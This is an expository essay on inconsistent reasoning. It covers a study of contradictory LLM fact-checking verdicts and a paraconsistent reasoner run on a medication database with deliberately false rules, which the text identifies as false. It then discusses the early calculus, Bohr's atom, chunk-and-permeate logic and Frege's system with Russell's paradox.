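| SimpleQA | larger | 0.736 | 58.4% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 0.624 | 49.9% | 0.570 |

The paired questions raised the score by about 6 points on average and reduced coverage by about 46 points. They also took roughly twice as much time and text. When half of the items are correct, macro-F1 is often close to the share of right verdicts, so we can use it to roughly estimate the number of right and wrong verdicts. By this estimate, the larger models gave about 66 right verdicts and 34 wrong ones per 100 SimpleQA items when asked one question. With paired questions, they gave about 43 right, 15 wrong and 42 gluts or gaps.

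If the single question worked equally well on the 58 items that got a definite verdict, it was right on only about 55% of the others, barely better than chance. The gluts and gaps would then mostly mark items the models knew little about, which is useful information. But the comparison favours the paired method, because the single-question judge had to give a verdict on everything, and any method that skips hard questions will tend to score better on the rest. A fairer comparison would let the single-question judge skip as many items, such as those where its three votes disagreed or its stated confidence was lowest. Allen and colleagues argue that models' confidence scores are too unreliable for this, but they didn't test it.

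The gain also varied by model. On GPQA, GPT-4o Mini scored lower with paired questions than with one question in all three prompt styles. When the prompt included worked examples, it treated 51% of the items as gluts and refuted another 46%, so it accepted fewer than 3% as correct, although half of the items were correct.

### How much of a glut comes from the prompt

About 30% of all items were gluts, in which a model contradicted itself by answering that it could verify the claim and also that it could refute it. Allen and colleagues call gluts "genuine LLM inconsistency" that rewording the claim cannot resolve.

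The detailed results suggest that the rates of gluts and gaps depend heavily on the instructions, even when the questions and model weights stay the same. With a short, direct prompt on SimpleQA, GPT-4o produced gluts on 5.8% of the items and gaps on 20.2%. With a longer prompt that told it to reason through several steps, it produced gluts on 56% and no gaps. The same change of prompt raised gluts from 12.5% to 62% for Llama 4 Scout and from 5.2% to 24.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

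The longer prompts set a different task from the short ones. The verification prompt tells the model that its goal "is not to find fault" but to see whether positive evidence exists. The refutation prompt tells it to build a case that the answer is incorrect. A person given these instructions for an unfamiliar claim, such as the release date of an obscure video game, might make a passable case for each side without holding inconsistent beliefs. Many of the gluts probably show that a model can argue for either side when it doesn't know the answer.

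The longer prompt also affects comparisons between models. With it, the two GPT models averaged 59% gluts on SimpleQA, the Llama models 53% and the Claude models 20%. With the direct prompt, the averages were about 10%, 11% and 4%, so the Claude models still had the fewest gluts, but by a much smaller margin. With the longer prompt, questions about video games produced gluts 63.6% of the time, compared with 35.7% for questions about history. An observer can therefore use a glut as a warning about a particular claim, but shouldn't read the overall rate as a measure of how inconsistent a model's beliefs are.

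### Ninety-two gluts in a medication database

The second part of the system is a reasoning program that combines the model's verdicts with a database of rules and facts. It uses Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, which is related to Belnap's. If any part of a sentence is undefined, the whole sentence is undefined, so the logic doesn't allow the step from "codeine can cause dependence" to "codeine can cause dependence, or Paris is in Spain". This restriction resembles Abelard's account of consequence. The last step of the proof of explosion also fails in this logic.

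Unlike the Logic of Paradox with its ordinary conditional, the version of this logic that the program uses lets us apply general rules. From "every opioid can cause dependence" and "codeine is an opioid", it follows that codeine can cause dependence. Adding the third codeine answer makes that claim a glut but leaves "codeine is an opioid" and "Paris is in France" unchanged. Of the logics considered here, this one comes closest to showing the observer where the problem is, although it still gives no way to choose between the two claims.

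Allen and colleagues tried the system on a medication database of 28 general rules, some deliberately false, and 200 facts about particular drugs. The program applied the rules to the facts and derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o judged each of these by the paired questions. The program found 92 gluts and 2 gaps. It had derived that all 25 opioids in the database were non-addictive, that 11 beta-blockers were safe for people with asthma, and that 7 fluoroquinolone antibiotics were safe for children, and GPT-4o refuted all of these statements.

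One of the gluts concerns Valium. Rule S0001 in the database falsely states that every benzodiazepine is non-addictive, and a separate fact states that Valium is a benzodiazepine. The program derived from these that Valium is non-addictive. GPT-4o answered that it could not verify this claim and could refute it. The program stored the refutation beside the derived claim and reported a glut.

The logic doesn't determine whether the rule or the fact is wrong, but the other results suggest it is the rule. The program used the same fact and a correct rule to derive that Valium is a sedative, and GPT-4o confirmed it. For all 11 benzodiazepines, GPT-4o also refuted the claim that the drug is non-addictive. One bad rule explains these refutations much better than 11 misclassified drugs.

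In the Valium case, the contradiction is between the database and GPT-4o, whose own two answers, "cannot verify" and "refuted", agree with each other. The 92 gluts are therefore a different kind of evidence from the 30% in the factuality test. They show that GPT-4o's answers about well-known drug risks were steady enough to expose errors in another source, which supports treating those answers as a usable body of belief on this subject.

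### What the logic guarantees

Allen and colleagues emphasise that the database stayed satisfiable despite the 92 gluts, meaning that some assignment of values made all its statements hold at once. A classical reasoner given the same statements would have derived every statement. But this result is not evidence about GPT-4o, because it comes from the way the program stores refutations. The program records "GPT-4o refutes that Valium is non-addictive" as a separate statement that is compatible with "Valium is non-addictive". If the model had refuted all 712 derived statements, the program would have found 712 gluts without explosion.

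The same is true of the theorems in the paper's title. Soundness means that the program's rules derive only what follows in the logic, and completeness means that they can derive everything that follows. Allen and colleagues prove that both properties survive when a language model supplies the values of the basic claims. They do this by showing that any fixed set of verdicts from a model is an assignment the logic already allows, and that any such assignment could be a model's set of verdicts. The proof would also hold if the verdicts were chosen by coin flips. Allen and colleagues say clearly that the theorems concern how the program handles the values, not the quality of the values.

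The proof requires fixed values, so the program stores the first verdict on each claim and reuses it. This design is reasonable for a database, but it hides variation that someone studying the model would want to see. If GPT-4o refutes a claim in two of three attempts, the program stores only "refuted". A fresh run might store a different verdict, and the program would not report the conflict.

The medication test shows only that GPT-4o recognised many false statements about familiar drugs, in an example that the researchers call deliberately artificial. They report the errors that the system caught, but not how many false statements the planted rules produced in total, so we can't tell how many it missed. A simple list of the places where GPT-4o disagreed with the database would have contained the same 92 items. The paraconsistent logic lets the program keep reasoning after it finds them.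 The researchers leave a comparison with a classical reasoner to future work, including how often a classical program would break down or need repair.

### False claims that stay in place

A logic that confines a contradiction doesn't remove the false half of it. In another demonstration, a user tells the program that Socrates is a human and then that he is a pig. GPT-4o refutes the second claim, and the program reports one glut and keeps "Socrates is a pig" in its database. "Valium is non-addictive" also stays in the database and still counts as at least true, and someone might act on it.

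The program can also draw further conclusions from this glut, because the logic accepts gluts as premises. If the database had a rule that doctors may prescribe non-addictive sedatives for long periods, the program would derive that doctors may prescribe Valium for long periods. GPT-4o would then judge the new statement too, and might refute it. But if it found the statement too vague to verify or refute, the result would be a gap, and a reader looking only at that line would not see that the statement rests on a claim the model had already rejected.

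Allen and colleagues argue that gluts and gaps limit the spread of errors, since the program can identify which conclusions rest on disputed premises and other software can treat those with caution. That would work if someone added a rule to the software, for instance that no one may act on a disputed claim or on anything derived from it. Such a rule resembles the strict version of Rescher and Manor's method, which accepts only what follows from every consistent subset. It has a similar drawback, because it would also block true claims that the model or the database contradicted.

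The program gives no warning about errors that don't produce a contradiction. If GPT-4o had wrongly accepted that Valium is non-addictive, the database and the model would have agreed, and the program would have reported no glut. This could easily happen with an outdated medical guideline that appears in both the database and the model's training text. Allen and colleagues accept that a wrong but definite verdict leads to false conclusions, as a wrong fact in any database would.

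## The early calculus and Bohr's atom

Long before logicians had formal paraconsistent logics, mathematicians and physicists got correct results from theories that critics accused of contradicting themselves. The calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed separately in the late seventeenth century, treated one quantity as both zero and not zero. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom relied on a theory of electricity and light that implied his atom should collapse. Philosophers disagree about how the people who used these theories avoided absurd conclusions without a special logic, and some deny that the theories were contradictory.

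### The slope of x²

The slope of a straight line is its rise divided by its run. The slope of a curve such as y = x² changes from point to point. To find the slope at a point x, early users of the calculus took a tiny step to the right, which Newton wrote as o.

1. The height of the curve at x is x², and its height at x + o is (x + o)² = x² + 2xo + o².
2. The rise between the two points is therefore 2xo + o².
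3. Dividing by the run, o, gives 2x + o.
4. Discarding the o that remains gives 2x.

At x = 3 the slope is 6, which is correct. A step of 0.1 would give 6.1 after the division, and a step of 0.001 would give 6.001.

The third line requires o to be nonzero, because 0/0 has no value, but the fourth requires o to be zero, because otherwise 2x + o and 2x are different numbers. If o is very small but not zero, the division is fine, but discarding o then gives only an approximation, and mathematicians claimed that the slope was exactly 2x.

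The philosopher George Berkeley made this objection in *The Analyst* in 1734, the year he became an Irish bishop. He accepted the mathematicians' results but attacked their reasoning. He complained that they suppose the increment is something, derive an expression that depends on this supposition, and then suppose the increment is nothing but keep the expression. Normally, someone who withdraws a premise has to give up whatever they derived from it. Berkeley called the vanished increments "ghosts of departed quantities". He was writing against mathematicians who rejected the mysteries of religion, and he thought that anyone who could accept this reasoning should not be so quick to object to theology.

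Berkeley also tried to explain why such bad reasoning gave good answers. He thought the mathematicians made two mistakes that cancelled. In the example above, the slope at a point is the slope of the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve there. Over a step o, the tangent rises by 2xo and the curve rises by 2xo + o², so treating the curve's rise as the tangent's makes the figure too large by o². Discarding the term that came from o² is an equal error in the other direction. Berkeley proved geometrically that the two errors were equal for the tangent of a parabola. His explanation is good, but it only works for someone who has another way of finding the tangent, and the calculus was most useful for problems where no other way was known.

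Nineteenth-century mathematicians removed the conflict by defining the slope as a limit, the number that 2x + o approaches as o shrinks. That number is 2x, because we can bring 2x + o as close to 2x as we like by making o small enough, and o is never zero. Newton had come close to this idea when he described slopes as the final ratios of vanishing quantities, but he had no exact definition of it. In the twentieth century Abraham Robinson produced a different consistent version, non-standard analysis, which includes positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. There the slope is the ordinary number closest to 2x + o.

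### Discarding o too early

For well over a century, then, mathematicians worked without an agreed account of what o was, and absurd conclusions could be reached in a step or two. If o is zero, someone could discard it in the first line, which makes the two heights equal, the rise 0, and every curve flat everywhere. Since 2o and o would both be zero, they could also write 2o = o and divide by o to get 2 = 1.

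Mathematicians avoided these results by doing the steps in a fixed order. They expanded, subtracted and divided while treating o as an ordinary quantity, and discarded it only at the end. They could also check the answers, because geometers had known the tangents of parabolas since ancient Greece. This order worked, but it was a habit, and the stated premises did not explain why o could be dropped in the fourth line but not in the first.

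Priest, who devised the Logic of Paradox, and Bryson Brown, a philosopher of science, proposed a formal description of this practice in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004). Their method splits the premises into "chunks", each of which is consistent. People reason classically within each chunk, and only results of a specified kind may pass, or "permeate", from one chunk to another.

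The calculus needs two compartments. In the first, o is not zero, and the slope is the rise divided by o. Ordinary algebra gives the equation "the slope of x² is 2x + o". Equations that state what a slope equals may pass into the second compartment, where o is zero and this one becomes "the slope of x² is 2x". The premise that o is not zero does not pass, and neither does the definition of a slope as something divided by o, which would have no value there.

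It matters a great deal which equations may pass from the first compartment to the second. If any equation could pass, 2 = 1 would follow again. In the first compartment, 2o/o = 2 and o/o = 1 are both valid. In the second, 2o and o are the same number, so 2o/o and o/o must be equal.

Letting a claim into a compartment whenever it is consistent with what is already there can make the compartment inconsistent, as Brown and Priest explain in a later paper, *Chunk and permeate II* (2015). Their argument is general, but we can illustrate it with the calculus. In the compartment where o is zero, "if o is not zero, then o is positive" and "if o is not zero, then o is negative" are both true, because classical logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. Each is consistent with the other compartment, where o is not zero and may have either sign. If both get in, o is both positive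 and negative there, and that compartment explodes. The filter therefore has to be a specific list of what may pass.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* raises an objection to the whole approach. Someone who believes that the slope is 2x because of this reasoning ought to believe all its premises together, so there should be an argument that uses them all at once, without compartments. If there isn't, chunk and permeate describes how people found the result but doesn't justify it. The objection seems right about what the method can establish alone, but for slopes, non-standard analysis offers a justification. The encyclopedia notes a close parallel between the two. Where chunk and permeate moves to a compartment in which o is zero, non-standard analysis takes the nearest ordinary number. Users of the old calculus were in effect following a sound procedure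 that nobody had yet justified.

### An atom that should collapse

In 1911 Ernest Rutherford proposed that an atom has a tiny, heavy, positively charged nucleus with electrons around it. Classical electrodynamics, the nineteenth-century theory of electricity, magnetism and light, could not explain why such atoms keep their size. In that theory an accelerating charge gives off radiation, and an electron on a circular path is always accelerating because its direction keeps changing. The electron would therefore lose energy, spiral inwards faster and faster, and reach the nucleus in well under a billionth of a second.

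Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, assumed that an atom has certain "stationary states" in which the electron circles the nucleus without radiating. Ordinary mechanics describes the motion in these states, but not the passage between them. During a passage the atom gives off light of a single frequency ν and loses energy hν, where h is a very small number that Max Planck had introduced in 1900 to explain the radiation from hot objects. Bohr wrote that this last assumption was in "obvious contrast to the ordinary ideas of electrodynamics" but appeared necessary to account for the experiments.

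The energies of the hydrogen atom can be derived in four steps. Hydrogen has one electron, with mass m and charge −e, moving at speed v in a circle of radius r around a nucleus with charge e.

1. The electrical attraction supplies exactly the force needed to hold the electron in its circle: e²/r² = mv²/r.
2. The electron's energy of motion is ½mv², which by step 1 equals e²/2r. Its potential energy is −e²/r. The total is E = −e²/2r, and the minus sign means that someone would have to supply energy to pull the electron away.
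3. Only some orbits are allowed. The angular momentum, mvr, must be a whole number n times h/2π.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give r = n²h²/(4π²me²). Putting this into step 2 gives the energy levels:

Eₙ = −2π²me⁴ / (n²h²)

Steps 1 and 2 are classical physics, and they allow an orbit of any size. Step 3 has no classical basis. Bohr first stated it in terms of energy, then showed that it amounts to this rule about angular momentum. Step 3 explains why atoms have a definite size, since the charges and masses in Rutherford's atom don't determine a length without h. Using the measurements of the day, Bohr calculated that the smallest orbit was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres across, about the size physicists already estimated for atoms.

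When the atom drops from level nᵢ to a lower level n_f, the energy it loses sets the frequency of the light:

ν = (2π²me⁴/h³) × (1/n_f² − 1/nᵢ²)

Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, called spectral lines. Physicists already knew that these frequencies followed a formula of exactly this form, but could not explain why. They had measured the factor in front of the bracket, the Rydberg constant expressed as a frequency, as 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. For a drop from the third level to the second, the formula gives 4.57 × 10¹⁴ per second, the frequency of hydrogen's bright red line.

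Bohr calculated the factor from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant, h, and got 3.1 × 10¹⁵. This is about 6% too low, which he attributed to uncertainty in the measured constants. That was reasonable, because the formula contains h cubed, so a 2% error in h alone would shift the answer by 6%. The physics text *Preliminary Survey* uses later measurements of the constants and gives a calculated value of 3.286 × 10¹⁵ and a spectroscopic value of 3.2906 × 10¹⁵, a gap of under 0.2%.

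The theory also explained why astronomers had seen 33 lines of one hydrogen series in the light of some stars, while nobody had seen more than 12 in a laboratory tube. In Bohr's theory the width of an electron's orbit grows with n², and at level 33 it is about the distance between molecules in a gas at a pressure of 0.02 millimetres of mercury. Gas in a laboratory tube is either too dense for such large atoms or so thin that there is too little of it for the lines to be visible.

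### Four times hydrogen, and a little more

The most impressive test came from light that physicists had credited to the wrong element. In the 1890s Edward Pickering published a series of lines from the star ζ Puppis that looked like hydrogen's, with extra lines in between. In 1912 the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced similar lines in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Bohr proposed that they came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. The nucleus of such an atom has twice the charge of hydrogen's, so e⁴ in the formula becomes 4e⁴ and every level is four times as deep:

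ν = 4 × (2π²me⁴/h³) × (1/n_f² − 1/nᵢ²)

For drops to the fourth level, 4/n_f² is 1/4, the same as in the hydrogen series that ends at the second level. Every second helium line therefore falls almost on top of a hydrogen line and the others fall between hydrogen lines, so observers had attributed the whole series to hydrogen.

Fowler replied that the numbers didn't quite fit. Bohr's formula required the ratio between the helium and hydrogen factors to be exactly 4, but the measured ratio was 4.0016, according to the American Institute of Physics's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy. The electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of mass, so the electron's mass m should be replaced by mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. The correction is slightly larger for hydrogen, whose nucleus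 is lighter, so the predicted ratio becomes 4.00163.

| Quantity | Bohr's theory | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen factor, with the constants of 1913 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.290 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hydrogen factor, with later constants | 3.286 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2906 × 10¹⁵ |
| Helium factor divided by hydrogen factor, nucleus fixed | 4 | 4.0016 |
| The same, nucleus moving | 4.00163 | 4.0016 |

The ratio is a much more precise test than the factor, because the poorly known values of e and h cancel. Fowler accepted the result, and in 1914 he used it in reverse to estimate that a hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, which is the modern figure. When Albert Einstein heard about the helium result in 1913, he exclaimed that Bohr's theory "must then be right". In 1951 he wrote that it still seemed a miracle to him that Bohr had found the laws of spectral lines on such an "insecure and contradictory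 foundation".

### What Bohr kept of the old theory

Besides the collapse, Bohr's theory conflicts with classical electrodynamics over the frequency of emitted light. In the classical theory, an orbiting electron emits light at its orbital frequency. In Bohr's atom, the electron circles 8.2 × 10¹⁴ times a second at the second level and 2.4 × 10¹⁴ times a second at the third, but the light it emits when it drops from the third to the second has a frequency of 4.57 × 10¹⁴ hertz, which matches neither.

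The conflict shrinks for large orbits. When an electron drops from level 101 to level 100, the light has a frequency within about 1.5% of the electron's orbital frequency in either level, and the agreement improves as the orbits grow. Bohr knew that classical electrodynamics gave correct results for slow vibrations, so he required the two frequencies to agree for large orbits. He supposed that the energy given off in forming an orbit is cnh times the orbital frequency, with c unknown. For large n, the frequency of the light is then 2c times the orbital frequency. The two are equal only if c is ½, and this value gives the energy levels above.

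Bohr therefore calculated a number describing the atom from a theory he had just set aside for the atom's interior. He trusted the theory where experiments had confirmed it and used it to describe light that had left the atom. He did not apply it to an electron in a small orbit, because there it predicted that the atom would collapse.

Brown and Priest describe this as another case of chunk and permeate. One compartment contains the circular orbits, the rule for choosing them and Planck's rule, and the whole derivation takes place there, from the force on the electron to the formula for the hydrogen spectrum. The other contains classical electrodynamics, which physicists needed to interpret their instruments. A spectroscope spreads light out with a grating of fine lines, and an observer uses the wave theory of light to calculate the wavelength from the positions of the bright bands. No other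 theory at the time could do this, so the measured value of 3.290 × 10¹⁵ depended on classical electrodynamics. The frequencies of the light have to pass between the compartments so that physicists can compare prediction and measurement. The claim that an accelerating electron radiates must stay out of the first compartment, where it would apply to the orbiting electron.

The compartments in Bohr's theory separate the inside of the atom from the apparatus that detects its light. This is easier to accept as a sensible division of labour than the split in the early calculus, which separates earlier and later steps of one calculation about the same small quantity.

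### Norton on knowing the subject

In chunk and permeate, the logic within each compartment is classical and the filter keeps a contradiction from implying everything, but someone has to choose the filter. The philosopher of physics John Norton thinks this choice is what needs explaining. He calls accounts that invoke non-standard logics "logic-driven" and says they don't match what scientists do. He defends a "content-driven" account, in which scientists use what they know about the subject to decide which inferences to trust.

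Norton accepts that the inconsistencies are real. In *A Paradox in Newtonian Gravitation Theory* (1992), he writes that working scientists commit themselves to inconsistent claims knowingly and even with enthusiasm. His example is Newton's theory of gravity applied to an infinite universe with matter spread evenly through it. To find the force on a body, we can pick any point as a centre and add up the pull of the matter in spherical shells around it. The shells beyond the body contribute nothing, so the body is pulled towards the chosen centre. Choosing another centre gives a different force, so the theory, taken at face value, implies any force we like. But the difference between the forces on two bodies of equal mass is the same whichever centre we choose. A physicist who notices this has a good physical reason to trust conclusions about how bodies move relative to one another and to distrust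 the rest.

Earlier, in *The Logical Inconsistency of the Old Quantum Theory of Black Body Radiation* (1987), Norton examined Planck's theory of the radiation from hot bodies, which treated the energies of tiny vibrating charges as both continuous and restricted to fixed steps. He extracted a consistent part of the theory and showed that Planck's law still follows from it. If the same is true of other inconsistent theories, their success isn't mysterious, because their results don't depend on the contradictions.

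Bohr's derivation seems to fit this pattern well. The four steps above use Coulomb's law for the attraction, ordinary mechanics, and two quantum rules, and these don't conflict with one another. His argument from large orbits adds only that two frequencies agree when n is large. The calculus is harder for Norton's approach, because the traditional derivation needs both "o is not zero" and "o is zero" as premises. The consistent versions replace the discarding step.

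The harmless part of a theory is easier to pick out once we know which results were right. A physicist who could accept good conclusions and reject bad ones could make any theory look successful. Norton's account therefore works only if scientists have reasons to trust an inference before they know whether its conclusion is true. Bohr had such reasons, since he restricted classical electrodynamics in the first pages of his paper. The helium ratio tested his theory on a number he hadn't fitted it to.

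Brown and Priest think that their method, chunk and permeate, is compatible with Norton's account. Norton described Planck's procedure as two domains of calculation with unstated restrictions on the exchange of results between them, and Brown and Priest present their method as a way of stating such restrictions. Their view seems fair. A physicist can use knowledge of the subject matter to decide which results may pass between compartments, and the formal method to check whether that choice keeps each compartment consistent. Written restrictions are also easier to criticise than a physicist's trained judgement.

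### Were the theories inconsistent?

In *Understanding Inconsistent Science* (2013), the philosopher of science Peter Vickers examines eight supposed cases of inconsistent science, including the calculus, Bohr's atom and Newtonian cosmology. He concludes that most count as inconsistent only if philosophers reconstruct the science in ways that depart too far from its history.

His treatment of Bohr shows how the argument works. In Vickers (2008), in *Bohr's Theory of the Atom*, the answer depends on which claims we include in the theory and what we take to follow from them. These three claims can't all be true:

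- The electron in a hydrogen atom is accelerating.
- Every accelerating charge radiates.
- The electron in the lowest state doesn't radiate.

But Bohr didn't assert the second one. He wrote that physicists generally recognised classical electrodynamics as inadequate for atom-sized systems. Saying that a rule has exceptions and then describing one isn't a contradiction. Vickers concludes that the theory became inconsistent only in 1917, when physicists added a principle about how quantum states respond to slow changes. Thomas Bartelborth had denied in 1989 that the early theory was inconsistent, and Ghins (2012) argues the same in *Bohr's Modelling of the Atom*, against what he calls a widespread belief.

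Brown and Priest concede a good deal of this. They accept that Bohr's own beliefs may have been consistent, for example if he regarded classical electrodynamics as useful for large-scale observations but unreliable inside atoms. They also point out that the collapse isn't itself a logical contradiction, since an atom could collapse even though real ones don't. But they reply that they were never asking about Bohr's beliefs. Physicists had to use classical electrodynamics to interpret the spectra, and the sentences the physicists used, taken together, imply both that the atom has a stable lowest state and that it doesn't. Bohr dealt with this by assuming for the time being that a stationary state emits no radiation, without any theory of why. Someone reasoning with his model still had to know where to stop applying the general rule that accelerating charges radiate.

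The calculus can be defended in a similar way, by reading "divide by o, then strike out whatever still contains o" as a recipe. A recipe asserts nothing, so it can't contradict itself, and many people who found slopes this way may never have had a view about what o was. The contradiction appears when someone tries to justify the recipe by saying what o is. This defence works for people who only wanted the answer, but it gives up the claim Berkeley attacked, that the steps prove the answer.

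Vickers asks which claims particular people used together and what they believed about them, instead of arguing about what "the theory" was. One reviewer, in *Eliminating inconsistency in science* (2014), found the method original and convincing. Vickers (2014) calls "Is the theory inconsistent or not?" a bad question, or at least an unimportant one. Dropping that question does reduce the disagreement about Bohr's atom. Both sides accept that the derivation of the energy levels uses mutually consistent premises, that the measurements depend on classical electrodynamics, and that nobody in 1913 could say exactly where the older theory stopped being true.

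### Lakatos on building before repairing

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, used Bohr's atom in a 1970 essay to argue that scientists may rationally keep working with an inconsistent theory. He thought we should judge a whole research programme, meaning a series of theories that share a core of assumptions and a plan for improving the rest. A programme is progressing if it keeps predicting new facts and some of the predictions succeed.

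Lakatos held that scientists sometimes graft a new programme onto an older one that contradicts it, as Copernicus's moving earth was grafted onto Aristotle's physics and Bohr's atom onto classical electrodynamics. He recommended quarantining the contradiction and continuing as long as the programme progresses. He still considered the contradiction a problem to solve, because a science that aims at truth must also aim at consistency. He rejected both the conservative response, which is to stop until someone has repaired the foundations, and the anarchist one, which treats the contradiction as a virtue or a feature of nature.

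The exchange with Fowler was one of Lakatos's best examples. A mismatch of 0.0016 in a ratio could have counted as a refutation. But Bohr had deliberately started with a simplified model, and letting the nucleus move was an obvious next improvement, so the apparent refutation became a success. Lakatos thought Bohr's programme would have led to this step even if Fowler had never objected.

Lakatos's advice survives most of Vickers's criticism. Even if Bohr's own beliefs were consistent, physicists were using two theories that nobody had reconciled, and waiting for someone to reconcile them would have delayed the helium result by more than a decade. The advice is less helpful to a scientist deciding when to stop, since a stalled programme may always recover. By the early 1920s Bohr's programme couldn't handle some atoms and effects, and quantum mechanics replaced it between 1925 and 1927.

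Quantum mechanics gives the same energy levels for hydrogen as Bohr's theory, apart from small corrections, but it doesn't keep the orbits. In the lowest state, the electron's orbital angular momentum is zero, whereas Bohr's rule gives h/2π. Both the right energies and the wrong angular momentum follow from Bohr's 1913 premises. Physicists had direct evidence for the energies from the frequencies of the light, but for a long time they had much less for the angular momentum. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent silver atoms through a magnet and saw the beam split, which physicists took as confirmation that orbits can point only in certain directions. They now explain the split by the electron's spin, which Bohr's theory didn't include.

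## Frege's logic and naive set theory

Whether Bohr's atom was inconsistent depends on which claims we count as part of the theory. That dispute hardly arises for the system of logic that the German mathematician Gottlob Frege published in two volumes in 1893 and 1903, because he stated all his axioms and rules and wrote out his proofs in full. In 1902 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell found a contradiction that follows from the axioms and rules in a few lines. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so every sentence in Frege's system is a theorem, including 2 + 2 = 5. But most of Frege's proofs about numbers didn't need the axiom that caused the contradiction, and some eighty years later logicians extracted a consistent derivation of arithmetic from them.

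### Arithmetic from logic

Frege wanted to explain how people know the truths of arithmetic. Immanuel Kant had held that mathematics needs intuition as well as reasoning, much as a geometry student may need to picture a figure. Frege thought that logic was enough for arithmetic, a view now called logicism. To prove this, he had to derive the laws of arithmetic from purely logical axioms, with every step explicit so that no one could rely on intuition without noticing. No existing logic was strong enough, so he invented a new one.

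He began from the observation that a statement of number is about a concept. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998), the same body of soldiers is 1 army, 5 divisions, 25 regiments or 24,000 people, depending on what we count. For Frege, a concept is anything that each object either falls under or doesn't, such as "planet". The extension of a concept is, roughly, the set of things that fall under it, and Frege treated extensions as objects too. He laid down this rule for them, his Basic Law V:

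The concepts F and G have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under each.

For example, "number that gives 5 when added to 4" and "number that gives 5 when added to 2²" have the same extension, because the number 1 is the only thing that falls under either. Frege considered the law one of pure logic, but he wrote in his 1893 preface that if anyone disputed his axioms, it would be over this one.

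### Russell's contradiction

The second volume was at the printer's when Russell wrote to Frege on 16 June 1902. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 53946* gives the letter in German and English. Russell expressed great admiration but mentioned "just one point where I have encountered a difficulty". He described the difficulty for predicates and for classes, and we can also state it for Frege's extensions.

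Most extensions aren't members of themselves. The extension of "cat" is a set, not a cat. But the extension of "thing that isn't a cat" isn't a cat either, so it is a member of itself.

1. An object is a member of F's extension exactly when it falls under F. Frege defined "x is a member of y" to mean that x falls under some concept whose extension is y. If x falls under F, it is therefore a member of F's extension. In the other direction, if x is a member of F's extension, then x falls under some concept G with that same extension. By Basic Law V the same things fall under F and G, so x falls under F.
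2. "Is not a member of itself" is a concept, because Frege's logic supplies a concept for every condition it can express. Call its extension r.
3. By step 1, any object x is a member of r exactly when x is not a member of x.
4. This holds for r too, so r is a member of r exactly when r is not a member of r.
5. If r is a member of itself, then it isn't, so it can't be. But if it isn't, then by step 4 it is. So r both is and is not a member of itself.

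Frege added an appendix to the second volume and began it by lamenting that a writer could have "one of the foundations of his edifice shaken after the work is finished". He derived the contradiction in two ways and traced it to the half of Basic Law V that step 1 uses, which states that if two concepts have the same extension, the same things fall under both. He proposed weakening that half so that two concepts could share an extension if they differed only in whether that extension itself fell under them. Much later, the American philosopher W. V. Quine showed that the repaired law would allow at most one object to exist, so 0 and 1 could not be different objects.

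A counting argument shows the problem with the original Basic Law V. Suppose there are only three objects, and every selection of them corresponds to a concept. There are eight selections, from none of the objects to all three, so the law requires eight different extensions. But extensions are objects, and there are only three. Adding objects makes the shortage worse, because each new object doubles the number of selections. Georg Cantor had already shown that infinite collections also have more selections than members.

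The contradiction alone doesn't show which premise to reject, because it depends on both Basic Law V and the assumption that every condition defines a concept. The philosopher Terence Parsons proved in 1987 that Basic Law V is consistent if the logic generalises only over objects, not concepts. Hamkins (2023), in *Fregean abstraction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory*, showed how to define an extension for every collection that a formula of standard set theory can describe, so that Basic Law V is true of all of them. Logicians can avoid the contradiction by weakening the law or by assuming fewer concepts, much as an observer could make three answers about codeine consistent by dropping any one of them.

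### Where Frege used the bad axiom

Frege derived arithmetic in two stages. He first used Basic Law V to prove a statement about numbers that philosophers now call Hume's principle:

The number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and the Gs can be paired off one to one.

A waiter who puts one knife beside every plate, with none left over, knows there are as many knives as plates without counting either. Hume's principle states the general rule that two concepts have the same number exactly when the objects falling under them can be paired one to one. Frege derived the laws of arithmetic from this principle using second-order logic, which can generalise over concepts ("every concept under which 0 falls…") as well as objects.

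Frege defined 0 as the number of things that aren't identical to themselves, since there are none. He defined 1 as the number of things identical to 0, 2 as the number of things identical to 0 or 1, and so on. A number m comes immediately before n if removing one object from a collection of n objects leaves m objects. For example, *Principia Mathematica* had two authors, Whitehead and Russell, and removing Russell leaves one, so 1 comes immediately before 2.

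Some of the laws now follow quickly. If some number came immediately before 0, there would be a collection whose number is 0 and which has at least one member. By Hume's principle, its members would pair off with the things that aren't identical to themselves. There are no such things, so the collection would have no members. Therefore no number comes immediately before 0. Two different numbers also can't have the same successor, because if two collections pair off, they still pair off after we remove one object from each.

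Proving that every number has a successor is harder, because listing numbers as far as anyone likes doesn't prove that the list never ends. Frege defined the natural numbers as 0 and everything that can be reached from it by passing from one number to the next, and gave an exact logical definition of "reached". It follows from this definition that if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to its successor, then every natural number has it. Frege used this principle, mathematical induction, to show that the number of numbers from 0 to n always comes immediately after n. For example, there are four numbers from 0 to 3. This gives infinitely many numbers without assuming them as an axiom.

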